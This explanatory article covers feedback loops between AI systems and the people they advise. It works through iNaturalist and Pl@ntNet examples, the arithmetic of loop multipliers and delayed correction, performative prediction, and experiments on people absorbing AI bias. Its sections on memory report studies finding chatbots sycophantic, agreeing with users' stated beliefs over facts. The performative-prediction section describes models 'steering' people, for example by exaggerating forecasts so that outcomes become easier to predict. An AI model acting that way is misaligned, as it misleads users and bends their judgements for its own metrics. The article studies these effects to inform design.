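# Feedback loops between AI systems and the people they advise: how they amplify or correct errors, and how to design them

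## What is a feedback loop between an AI adviser and its users?

A feedback loop between an AI system and its users exists when the system's output changes people or the world, and that change returns to the system as input or training data. Recommender systems, navigation apps and chatbots are all part of such loops. Their makers train them on what users do, and users bring the results of earlier advice into their next question. An error in the loop may grow, shrink or stay about the same from one round to the next.

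The nature-recording platform iNaturalist provides a small example. People upload photographs of plants and animals, an image-recognition model suggests names, and users accept a suggestion or enter another name. In the forum thread *North American Sinea ID and the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem*, an experienced user described how identifications of *Sinea*, a genus of assassin bugs, went wrong. Two widespread species, *Sinea spinipes* and *Sinea diadema*, look almost identical. Telling them apart takes a close view of one lobe behind the head, where *diadema* has small spines and *spinipes* has blunt bumps. This person thinks early users saw a very spiny insect and picked the name that sounded spiny. The model learned from those records and began to suggest *spinipes* with high confidence, even for young insects that nobody can assign to either species from a photograph. New users accepted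 the suggestion, and their records became training data for the next model.

The cycle has four parts: a person judges, a model learns from the judgement, the model advises, and the advice shifts the next person's judgement. If any part is missing, the loop is open. If users ignored the suggestion, or if iNaturalist never trained on names its own model had supplied, the original mistake would remain in the database but would not multiply.

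The strength of this loop is uncertain. The forum account is a reconstruction and doesn't count the wrong records, although one reader checked and found a mistaken *spinipes* among their own that had come from the model. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* reports a similar pattern in Brazil, where users endorsed wrong names that the model had suggested, often those of European or North American species. However, *Quantifying error in occurrence data*, which compares iNaturalist records with herbarium specimens, cites recent work in which the model's suggestion influenced later identifications less than people had assumed, though it accepts that a novice's first identification will probably be the model's. Other users often review these identifications, but this only partly keeps errors out of the training data. According to the platform's help page, as quoted by a forum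 user, training prioritizes confirmed records but also includes unconfirmed ones.

The *Sinea* mistake is a bias, meaning a systematic error in judgement that leads people wrong in the same direction. Noise is random scatter, as when blurred photographs lead one user to guess too high and another too low. Pooling thousands of judgements cancels most of the noise but leaves the bias, so a model that learns from many people can learn their shared mistake very accurately.

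### Three speeds

Within a conversation, a feedback loop takes only seconds. A chatbot bases each reply on the text so far, so a user who adopts a suggestion and repeats it in the next message changes the text behind the next reply, though the model itself stays the same. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) isolates this kind of loop in populations made up entirely of language models. The experiment tested how the population's own choices changed later ones as recommendations accumulated, while the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the available options stayed fixed.

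Stored memory extends the loop across conversations, over days or months. Many chatbots condense past conversations into notes about the user and retrieve them later. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a failure in which a new task calls for factual evidence or newer information, but the model relies on a belief the user once voiced. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested the effect using synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. Across three memory systems and five models, memory produced more sycophancy than the plain chat history did, and extracting notes from the conversation contributed substantially to the increase.

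Results from real conversations are more uneven. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice with and without each student's history, and used another model to judge whether the answers attributed any fault to the person asking. A memory profile of the student raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout's agreement did not change significantly with the profile, but it rose by 25% with the raw conversation and by 15% with an artificial conversation unrelated to the student, so some of the effect may come from the mere presence of earlier text. The experiment measured how a user's past affects the model,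 which is one half of the loop. It did not measure whether the more agreeable advice then changed the students.

Retraining is the slowest route, but it reaches furthest because it changes the advice everyone gets, including people who had no part in the original mistake. iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) announced a model on 7 January that was trained on data exported on 16 November, and said that a new one follows every month or two. A wrong name entered in late November therefore couldn't affect suggestions through retraining until the next model at the earliest.

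*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes the same cycle for language models. Biased outputs shape people's decisions, the decisions have biased outcomes, and those outcomes enter the text and feedback data for the next model. The studies it cites address separate links in this cycle. For example, one finding is that model outputs often exaggerate the biases of the people who wrote the training data. It is harder to show that the links connect, and how strongly, than to show that each one exists.

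### Amplifying, damping and correcting

Engineers call feedback positive when it amplifies a deviation and negative when it reduces one, whether the effect is good or bad. In everyday speech the same words mean good and bad, and research papers can confuse the two usages. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) cites a description of a "negative feedback loop" in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so makes them more likely to reoffend. An engineer would call that loop positive because each round makes the problem bigger.

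A feedback loop is amplifying if each round enlarges a deviation, and damping if each round shrinks the deviation from some target. Either kind can help or harm, and iNaturalist has helpful and harmful examples of each.

The *Sinea* loop is amplifying and harmful, but iNaturalist also has a helpful amplifying loop involving the species its model can suggest. Once users have supplied about 60 observations and 100 photographs of a species, the model can learn to suggest it, which makes the app more useful and gives people a reason to record more. According to iNaturalist's *vision suggestion updates*, the June 2017 model covered 17,246 species and its successor a few months later covered 20,217. By January 2026 the model covered 112,613 taxa, including some broader groups such as genera. This growth is consistent with an amplifying loop, though the platform would also have gained species if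 people had joined for other reasons.

The feedback loop dampens errors when users catch them. If someone accepts a wrong suggestion and others correct it, the corrected record becomes training data, and the model is less likely to repeat the error. iNaturalist sometimes removes a species from its model after the community corrects misidentifications of that species.

The harmful damping loop involves a second model, which estimates where each species lives and can hide suggestions for species it rates as unlikely near the photograph. In *CV Has Stopped Recognizing Eastern Grey Squirrels In Introduced Range*, a user in southwestern British Columbia complained that the site had stopped suggesting the eastern grey squirrel and offered native species instead. According to the user, people in the region record the grey squirrel more often than any other squirrel. Someone else in the thread found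 that the image model still ranked the right animal first. The filter had removed it because the location fell below the range model's threshold. If newcomers then accept a native squirrel from the list, their records support the range model's old map. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* acknowledges a related failure in Germany, where the range model still flagged Italian cave salamanders as unexpected after more than 60 observations of a well-documented introduced population. Such a filter is useful against mistyped locations, but when an animal really has moved, it pulls the records towards an out-of-date map.

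So a damping loop is only as good as its target. A correcting loop is a damping loop whose target is the truth, or another standard that one can defend. The plant-identification app Pl@ntNet attempts to build one. Its users see the model's suggestions, then confirm them or propose another species, much as on iNaturalist, but the votes carry different weights. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, give the formula. A user who has correctly identified *n* species has the weight

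*w* = *n*^0.5 − *n*^0.2 + 0.74

and a name counts as valid once the votes behind it have a total weight of at least 2 and make up at least 70% of the weight cast. A newcomer starts at 0.74. Someone with eight species passes 2 and can validate a record alone, and someone with 100 species has a weight of about 8.2.

Suppose three newcomers accept the same wrong suggestion and one user with 100 species votes for the right name. The newcomers' votes have a combined weight of 2.2, while the other user's vote makes up 79% of the total weight, so the right name enters the training data. If all votes counted equally and a two-thirds majority decided, the rule that Lefort and colleagues attribute to iNaturalist, the wrong name would win with 75% of the votes.

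Pl@ntNet's algorithm counts an identification as correct when it matches the current consensus, updates users' weights accordingly, recalculates the consensus from the new weights, and repeats this until the results settle. A mistake that most users share would therefore increase the weight of the users who make it. To test the method against a more reliable standard, the researchers identified 98 botanical experts among the users and treated their identifications as the truth for 26,811 observations. In this test, weighting users by the range of species they had identified improved the labels.

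### Five routes back into the system

Many loops don't involve users agreeing or disagreeing with a suggestion. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the loops by which part of the system a decision changes. They start with a person who has certain real characteristics. The system measures some features that stand in for those characteristics, a model predicts an outcome from the features, and a decision follows. The decision can then affect this process in five places.

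| What the decision changes | Name of the loop | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Sampling | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and so disappear from its data | Representation bias: the data do not match the population |
| What people are like | Individual | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinion | Historical bias: the data accurately describe people whom earlier unfair decisions have changed |
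| What the system measures about them | Feature | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement bias: the measure departs from the thing it stands for |
| What outcome occurs | Outcome | A lender expects a default and charges more interest, which makes default likelier | Measurement bias |
| What data the model learns from | Model | An employer sees the later performance only of the candidates it hired | Representation bias |

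The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. A student who responds to a college's admission rule by becoming better prepared has changed as a person, whereas one who only practises for the entrance test has changed only their test score. Whether the college should welcome the response depends on this difference. Pagan and colleagues complain that researchers do not always distinguish the two loops. They call both cases adversarial because the student acts strategically to obtain a better decision.

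Retraining on new data creates a feedback loop when a system's decisions determine which cases it sees. A bank, for example, sees repayment only from the applicants it approves, and the same problem occurs in policing and medicine. If the bank could somehow also learn how the applicants it rejected would have repaid, its dataset would grow without depending on its decisions, and retraining would not by itself create a loop.

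One decision can feed back through several routes at once. Refusing a loan may change a person's finances, credit score and willingness to apply again, and it keeps their case out of the training data. Under this scheme, the *Sinea* cycle is mainly an outcome loop, because the suggestion changes the name a user enters and the model then treats that name as the correct answer. It is also an individual loop if the suggestion changes what users believe *spinipes* looks like.

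### What a simulated recommender did

To see the routes' effects over time, Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users, each with a level of interest between 0 and 1 in one item, such as a video. A simple statistical model used each user's past clicks to predict the probability that they would click on it. The platform recommended the video if that probability was above one half and retrained the model after each round. The researchers ran a separate example for each kind of loop.

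In the sampling example, the platform began with 496 users from a group whose average interest was 0.7 and 504 from a group whose average was 0.3. Each user who did not get the recommendation left and was replaced by a new one. The chance that the new user came from a given group equalled that group's current share of the platform, to imitate people's habit of joining others like themselves. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 to 89, where it stayed. Pagan and colleagues hesitate to call this loop positive or negative. The groups started at almost equal size, so the rules for leaving and joining created the imbalance rather than enlarging an existing one.

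In the individual example, users' interests polarised. Each recommendation raised a user's interest and each omission lowered it, so people who began above the midpoint drifted towards the top of the scale and the rest drifted towards the bottom. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people lose interest in whatever the platform doesn't show them. The example shows what would happen if recommendations affected people this way, but it can't show that they do.

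The feature example ended much better, and the loop corrected a systematic error without anyone intervening. The two groups had the same average interest, but the platform's initial measurements had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for everybody and a bias that put one group's interest 0.2 too low on average. As fresh clicks gradually replaced these measurements, the noise diminished, and after 50,000 steps the bias was close to zero.

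It could do so because the new clicks reflected what users liked. In the outcome example they did not, because a recommendation made a click 20% more likely and the lack of one made it 20% less likely. The model started out unbiased and ended up overestimating one group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimating the other's by about as much. More clicks would not have helped, because the model already predicted clicks well, but clicks were no longer a fair measure of interest. This is probably the most useful contrast in the simulation for designers, because both platforms would be retraining on what their users did and would look much alike to the people running them.

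Pagan and colleagues conclude that whether a loop is labelled amplifying or damping matters less than the state it settles into. Amplification can stop at a limit, and damping can overshoot and make a system oscillate. In the simplest case, whether an error grows or shrinks depends on the factor by which each round multiplies it.

### Where the subject comes from

The vocabulary of feedback loops is older than machine learning. Control engineers developed it for machines that regulate themselves, such as thermostats, and in 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics". In this tradition, engineers add feedback loops on purpose to keep an output steady despite disturbances. The term took on negative connotations later, in writing about AI, because of loops that nobody had planned.

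Many of those were in online shops and media. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* traces a line of recommender research from 2009 to 2020 in which feedback made users' choices more alike and gave popular items a further advantage. But most studies of recommenders look at only one pass, from the recommendation to the user's choice.

In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) want to make the whole feedback loop a field of study. They define human-AI coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. People took recommendations from librarians, friends and television advertisements before AI, but they argue that AI has made recommendations more pervasive, more persuasive, faster and more complex in their interactions, and that recommendations now leave a more complete record of what people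 chose.

They also distinguish between a loop's effects on individuals, on items such as products or posts, on the model, and on the system as a whole. These effects can differ between levels. In 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. The route made sense for each driver, but together the drivers blocked the streets so badly that residents could not get out of their driveways. The apps then use the resulting travel times to produce the next set of directions.

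Pedreschi and colleagues describe measurement as the field's weak point. The available data typically record what users chose at one moment but not the recommendations that came before, and researchers have no information on how often platforms retrain their models. Existing studies therefore use real data mostly to validate theoretical models of the loop. To observe a loop directly, researchers would need a round-by-round record of what the system recommended, how people reacted, and when the platform used those reactions to train a new model. They could then measure, for instance, how the variety of people's purchases changes after each retraining.

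## What determines whether an error grows, fades or persists?

An error grows when an AI adviser adds to it faster than outside evidence removes it. Two lines of arithmetic make this precise, using invented numbers that do not describe any particular product.

Suppose a group of people overestimate a risk by 3 percentage points, so their bias *h* is 3. An AI learns from their judgements and ends up with a bias α times as large, where α is the machine amplification. The AI exaggerates the bias it learned if α is above 1 and reduces it if α is below 1. People then consult the AI and move a fraction *k* of the way towards its judgement, where *k* is their reliance on the AI. In the same round, evidence that the AI has not influenced, such as accident statistics, removes a fraction *c* of their error, where *c* is the independent correction.

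AI's bias = α*h*

People's next bias = (1 − *k* − *c*)*h* + *k*α*h*

People's next bias is therefore *m* times their present one, where

*m* = 1 + *k*(α − 1) − *c*

This is the loop multiplier, *m*. Each round, the AI increases the error by a fraction *k*(α − 1) of its current size, and the evidence removes a fraction *c*. If the AI adds more than the evidence removes, *m* is above 1 and the error grows. If *m* is between 0 and 1, the error fades.

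If an AI exaggerates by half (α = 1.5) and people move a tenth of the way towards it (*k* = 0.1), the AI adds 5% to the error in every round. With weak outside evidence (*c* = 0.02), *m* is 1.03, and the 3-point bias grows to about 4.0 points after ten rounds. With stronger evidence (*c* = 0.1), *m* is 0.95, and the bias falls to about 1.8 points. The AI and people's reliance on it are the same in both cases. After one round the biases would be 3.09 and 2.85 points, so a short study could easily miss the difference.

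Reliance has the opposite effect when α is below 1, because relying more on the AI makes the bias shrink faster. Suppose the AI halves the bias it learns (α = 0.5) and *c* is 0.02. At a reliance of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.93, and about 1.5 points of bias remain after ten rounds. At a reliance of 0.3, the multiplier is 0.83, and only about 0.5 points remain. General advice to trust AI less would therefore slow the correction here, though it would help with an AI that exaggerates bias. Choosing the right advice requires measuring α for the task.

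### Settling in the wrong place

So far the AI's only bias has been the one it learned from its users. Suppose it also has a constant bias of 5 points, perhaps from old training data or an instruction from its developer. With α = 1.5, *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.1, people's next bias becomes 0.95*h* + 0.5. The multiplier is still 0.95, so the loop is still damping, but people's bias now moves towards 10 points instead of zero. At 10 points, the 0.5 that the AI adds exactly replaces the 5% that fades. People who started 3 points off end up 10 points off, and the AI's bias reaches 20.

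If the machine has a constant bias *b*, people's error settles at *kb*/(1 − *m*). So even when α is below 1, relying more on the AI removes their original error sooner but leaves them with more of the machine's. For example, if the AI halves its users' errors but has a constant bias of 5 points, and *c* is 0.02, their error settles at 7.1 points with a reliance of 0.1 and at 8.8 with a reliance of 0.3.

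A developer may be able to predict where the loop will settle from three successive measurements, using a shortcut that Hardt (2026) derives for loops of this form in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In the case that ends at 10, people's bias goes from 3 to 3.35 to 3.68. The changes are 0.35 and 0.33, and their ratio before rounding is 0.95, which is the multiplier. Dividing the first change, 0.35, by 1 − 0.95 gives 7, which is the total change from the starting point of 3 to the final value of 10.

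Hardt points out that the method fails if the AI's influence or the outside conditions change from round to round. It is also sensitive to small measurement errors when *m* is close to 1. For example, measuring *m* as 0.97 instead of 0.95 would put the predicted resting point near 15.

### Corrections that are too strong or too late

A correction can make an error worse if it is too large. Suppose a developer measures the error in each round and subtracts *g* times that error, leaving 1 − *g* times the old one. If *g* is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks smoothly. If *g* is between 1 and 2, the correction overshoots, so the error changes sign each round but still shrinks. If *g* is above 2, the error changes sign each round and grows.

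Two teams can accidentally remove twice the error if each corrects it separately. Suppose an assistant overstates a risk by 4 points. One team retrains it to lower its estimates by 4 points, and another tells users to subtract 4 points from its estimates. Either fix would work alone, but together they amount to *g* = 2, and users now understate the risk by 4 points.

Delay makes much gentler corrections unstable. A developer often acts on the error of the previous round, because measuring takes time. A new iNaturalist model, for instance, reflects records that are already several weeks old. With one round of delay the rule becomes

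next error = current error − *g* × previous error

If the error is multiplied by the same number λ in each round, then λ² = λ − *g*, which gives λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4*g*))/2. When *g* is above 1/4, the number under the square root is negative, and the error swings back and forth across zero. The size of λ is then √*g*, so the swings shrink if *g* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The table follows a 4-point error that was also 4 points in the previous round.

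| *g* | Error in rounds 0 to 5, no delay | Error in rounds 0 to 5, one round of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 | 4, 3.2, 2.4, 1.8, 1.3, 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 4, 2, 0, −1, −1, −0.5 |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4 |
| 1.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5, 0.3, −0.1 | 4, −2, −8, −5, 7, 14.5 |
| 2.5 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5, 20.3, −30.4 | 4, −6, −16, −1, 39, 41.5 |

Removing the whole error at once (*g* = 1) is ideal when there is no delay, but with a one-round delay it makes the error oscillate indefinitely.

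These limits come from mathematics that predates machine learning, some of it from population biology. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, gives the general condition and credits it to Simon Levin and co-authors and to Kuruklis. The Levin paper is probably Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*. For a delay of *d* rounds, the error dies out only if

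0 < *g* < 2 cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1))

The upper limit on the strength of correction is 2 with no delay, 1 with one round of delay, about 0.62 with two and about 0.45 with three. Swings start at much lower strengths. The threshold for them, which Chatzarakis and Stavroulakis (2006) describe as well known, works out at 1/4 for one round of delay and about 0.15 for two. A developer who cannot measure errors faster therefore has to make smaller corrections.

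### When repeated retraining settles

The loop multiplier also appears in a more general theory of models that change their own data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. The idea goes back at least to 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. On a square plot with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the outcome's response to the forecast is a line from the left edge to the right. If the line has no breaks, it must cross the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, so the forecast at that point comes true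 even after publication.

Perdomo and colleagues extend this idea to repeated retraining. A company releases a model, people react to it, the company fits the next model to the resulting data, and so on. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives the same model back. Their theorem guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable model under these conditions:

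- A small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The number ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model.
- A small change in the data causes only a small change in the direction in which training pushes the model. The number β limits this effect.
- The penalty for a wrong answer curves upwards steeply enough that each dataset has one clear best model. The number γ measures the curvature.
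- εβ/γ is below 1.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original distance. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples showing that retraining may never converge if any one of the conditions fails. The training objective of a large neural network does not satisfy the curvature condition, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a chatbot.

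A stable model may not be the best one, even by the company's own measure. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to a school. Suppose that, without forecasts, 70% of one group of students pass a course and 30% of another group do. Forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, so moving a forecast 10 points further from 50% moves the pass rate 2 points in the same direction. If the school forecasts 70% for the stronger group, 74% pass. It retrains the model and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% pass. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at 75% for the stronger group and 25% for the weaker one, where they match the actual pass rates.

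However, if the school judges models by their average squared error, a model can score better by exaggerating. If it forecasts 83% and 17%, the pass rates become about 77% and 23%. The forecasts are then wrong by more than 6 points, but the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. Part of the improvement comes from the lower forecast causing more of the weaker students to fail.

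A model can reduce its error by fitting people better as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving them to where they are easier to predict, which they call steering. The theory calls a model best if it has the lowest prediction error after people have reacted, a standard that users would not necessarily endorse. Users would not necessarily endorse stability either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable, however the predictions influence the data, and also shows that they are often undesirable.

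A developer can easily check whether a model is stable by collecting current data, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. Checking whether a different model would do better after release is much harder, because nobody has seen how people would react to it. When influence is weak, a stable model is close to the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the distance between them is at most proportional to ε.

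#### Sudden jumps and strong influence

The guarantee no longer holds if people react abruptly to forecasts. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast below one half makes the event happen and a forecast of one half or more prevents it. If the model is retrained on the latest outcome, its forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A school that tutors every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off comes close to this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that students' likelihood of graduating from Wisconsin's public schools changes suddenly at the cut-off for intervention.

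Their remedy is for the developer to keep the successive versions of the model and pick one at random for each case. If the training method has low regret, meaning that its average error is close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, the mixture is stable no matter how people respond. In the flipping example, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest has this property. The forecasts run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on towards one half. This ends the swings, but a forecast of one half is still wrong by one half every time. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses how to reach stability with as few releases as possible.

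Hardt treats strong influence differently, by assuming that part of the outcome follows the prediction and the rest does not depend on the model. On a video platform, the independent part might be a video's quality. If watch time is 90% the platform's prediction and 10% quality, the multiplier is 0.9, and with repeated retraining the prediction still converges to the video's quality.

Suppose the influence is stronger and each predicted minute generates 1.5 minutes of viewing. With plain retraining, errors would now keep growing. A penalty on large predictions, called regularization, prevents this by dividing every update by 1 plus the penalty. A penalty of 1 lowers the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75. The predictions then settle at a fifth of their correct size, so a video worth ten minutes gets a prediction of two and a video worth five gets one. The videos are still ranked correctly, which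 may be enough for ordering them, but predictions this far off would not be acceptable for estimating a patient's risk.

The result is encouraging, but the signal that survives can be wrong. The 5-point machine bias in the earlier example was also independent of what users did, and people's judgements settled on it. A lasting prejudice among users would survive retraining just as well as a video's quality does.

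### How much bias copying can add

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a simpler loop in which a model's outputs become training data without changing what anyone believes. For example, some people tag their photographs by hand and others let a model do it. Both sets go online, and the next model learns from all of them.

In each round, people label *P* new examples and the AI labels *A*. Let δ be the largest amount by which a model's bias can differ from the bias of the data it learned from. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

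δ(*P* + *A*)/*P*

Suppose δ is 2 percentage points, and each round adds 1,000 human labels and 4,000 machine labels. The limit is 2 × 5,000/1,000 = 10 points. At that limit, the data are 8 points off and the model adds 2 more. The new labels also average 8 points off, because 80% are machine labels that are 10 points off and 20% are human labels with no added bias, so the error in the data stays at 8 points. If people supplied half of the labels, the limit would be 4 points.

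The proof assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset grows. It also assumes that the human labels always come from the same source and that the AI has not influenced them. This second assumption is probably the proof's weakest point when applied to an AI adviser. If people absorb the model's bias and then label photographs by hand, their labels count towards *P* but no longer correct anything.

A model's δ depends partly on how it handles uncertainty. In a hypothetical set of photographs of healthcare workers, nothing shows whether each person is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". If there are as many new photographs as old ones, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 83%. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%, but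 its guesses are right 56% of the time rather than 67%.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound by running the loop on three tasks. In the first, half of the images in a large collection showed dogs. Over about 90 rounds, the model's tendency to answer "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively because the dataset kept growing, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase in "dog" answers.

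The second task was to label who was doing what in a photograph. For activities in which 70% of the people in the data were women, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. Because δ was so large, the bound soon reached 100%, which was too high to be informative. After 16 rounds, the models predicted "female" 97% of the time when 80% of the labels were machine-made, and 95% of the time when half were. For activities with mostly men, the female share fell from 31% in the data to below 10% in the predictions, so the loop exaggerated both stereotypes.

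In the third task, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences. When it chose words partly at random, the average number of quotation marks in its output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with 0.1 in the human text. This exceeded the theory's limit for that number of rounds, although the search method does not meet the theory's conditions. Overfitting the model, or training it until it nearly reproduces its data, lowered the final number to 0.8. But it also made the text less coherent and raised the share of five-word sequences copied from the training data from 11% to 25%.

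The same experiment accidentally produced a helpful amplifying loop. About 23% of the human sentences were toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's were. In the version that searched for probable text, the figure fell to 11.5% as the model learned from its own output. Taori and Hashimoto note that, by the same argument, if a model is reliably less biased than its data, feeding its output back reduces the bias over time, which corresponds to α below 1 in the two-line model.

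Even when a model copies its data perfectly, old errors may take a long time to go away. Keeping old training data makes a loop harder to disturb, but it also slows the removal of these errors. Hardt calculates how quickly they fade in language models trained on a mixture of human and machine text. If each training set replaces the last and contains 20% fresh human text, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a fifth every round. If developers instead keep all their data, and a fifth of each addition is human text, multiplying the number of rounds by a thousand would cut the gap only to about a quarter of its size.

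### What these models leave out

A single multiplier treats all users alike. With α = 1.5, *c* = 0.06 and an average reliance of 0.1, *m* is 0.99 and the error slowly fades. If half of the users instead have a reliance of 0.2, the other half ignore the AI, and each half has its own personalised version, the multipliers are 1.04 and 0.94. After ten rounds the average bias is still about 3 points, but it is 4.4 in the half that relies on the AI and 1.6 in the half that ignores it.

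The correct ranking that Hardt found can also fail when prominent display increases viewing more for some items than for others. Suppose one video would get 3 minutes of viewing on its own merits and another would get 2, but display has an influence of 0.5 on the first and 0.8 on the second. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 6 minutes for the better video and 10 for the worse one.

People's past interactions with a system also affect how they respond to it. The basic theory of performative prediction leaves this out, because it assumes that releasing the same model twice always produces the same data. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues for models that track each user's internal state. In its example, watch time equals a video's quality multiplied by the viewer's attention span. After each video, attention halves and then rises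 by that video's quality. With a steady quality of 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the platform halves the quality, watch time first drops to 1, then keeps falling to 0.5 as attention declines. A test that ended after one lower-quality video would measure only two thirds of the eventual drop in watch time.

The growth of real errors also levels off. A bias in a percentage answer cannot grow 3% a round for ever, and in the photograph experiment growth had to slow as the female share neared 100%. Once the response is nonlinear, the error may settle at any of several levels, depending on where it starts.

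*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a company that trains each model on the decisions people made with the previous one. The next model is better if people improve on the AI's advice and worse if they make it worse. The models stop changing in quality when people's decisions are exactly as good as the advice. The company cannot tell whether its models are getting better or worse, because it scores them by how closely they agree with those same decisions.

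To estimate the curve, Sühr and colleagues had 1,408 people each solve ten knapsack problems, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The participants saw suggestions from models of varying quality, and the researchers could compute the best answer. People improved on the suggestions at many levels of quality, though they sometimes submitted something worse. Paying them for better answers had no detectable effect. The estimated curve implies that the loop would settle at about 92% of the maximum value, but this extrapolates from single rounds.

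Finally, people's reliance on an AI changes with experience. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by Góis and colleagues in which inaccurate predictions reduce users' trust in a model and so weaken its influence. In the two-line model, this could stop an error from growing. With α = 1.5 and *c* = 0.02, the multiplier drops from 1.03 to 0.995 if people notice the problem and cut their reliance from 0.1 to 0.03. But people who share the AI's bias may notice only that it agrees with them, and trust it more. If their reliance rises to 0.2, the multiplier becomes 1.08 and the error doubles in nine rounds instead of twenty-three.

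## Do people learn an AI's biases, and do they learn its corrections?

People do learn biases from an AI, and they can carry them into judgements they make without it. The most detailed evidence comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. The experiments measure how much a machine exaggerates the bias it learns (α in the two-line model) and how far people then move towards the machine (*k*).

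People can follow an AI's advice without learning from it. Someone who accepts a wrong suggestion may still judge well once the suggestion is gone. But if they have learned the bias, they will repeat it in cases where they had no advice, and a developer may then collect those answers as new human data. Some experiments measure only whether people follow an AI, so they can't show whether people learn from it.

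### One pass through the loop

In Glickman and Sharot's main experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 that blended a sad expression into a happy one, so the researchers knew the right answer for every group. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants called 53% of them sad. Much of this 3-point bias came from inexperience, as participants called 57% of the groups sad in the first of four blocks of trials and 52% in the rest.

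The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified 65% of them as sad, a bias of 15 points, so α was about 5. The network also retained a beginners' error that the people were already making less often.

Another 50 people first did the task alone for 150 trials. They too started with a slight bias that soon faded, and on average they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same faces, and could change their own. When the network gave a different answer, they changed theirs 33% of the time. In a separate test without an adviser, people changed their answers 4% of the time.

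People can switch to the network's answer without learning its bias, so Glickman and Sharot measured learning from the first answer in each trial, which people gave before they saw how the network had classified those faces. The share of these answers that were "sad" rose from 51% in the first block with the network to 61% in the sixth and last. By then, people had moved about three quarters of the way from their own baseline to the network's 65%. Averaged over all six blocks, the shift had a standardised size (*d*) of 0.84, which psychologists count as large.

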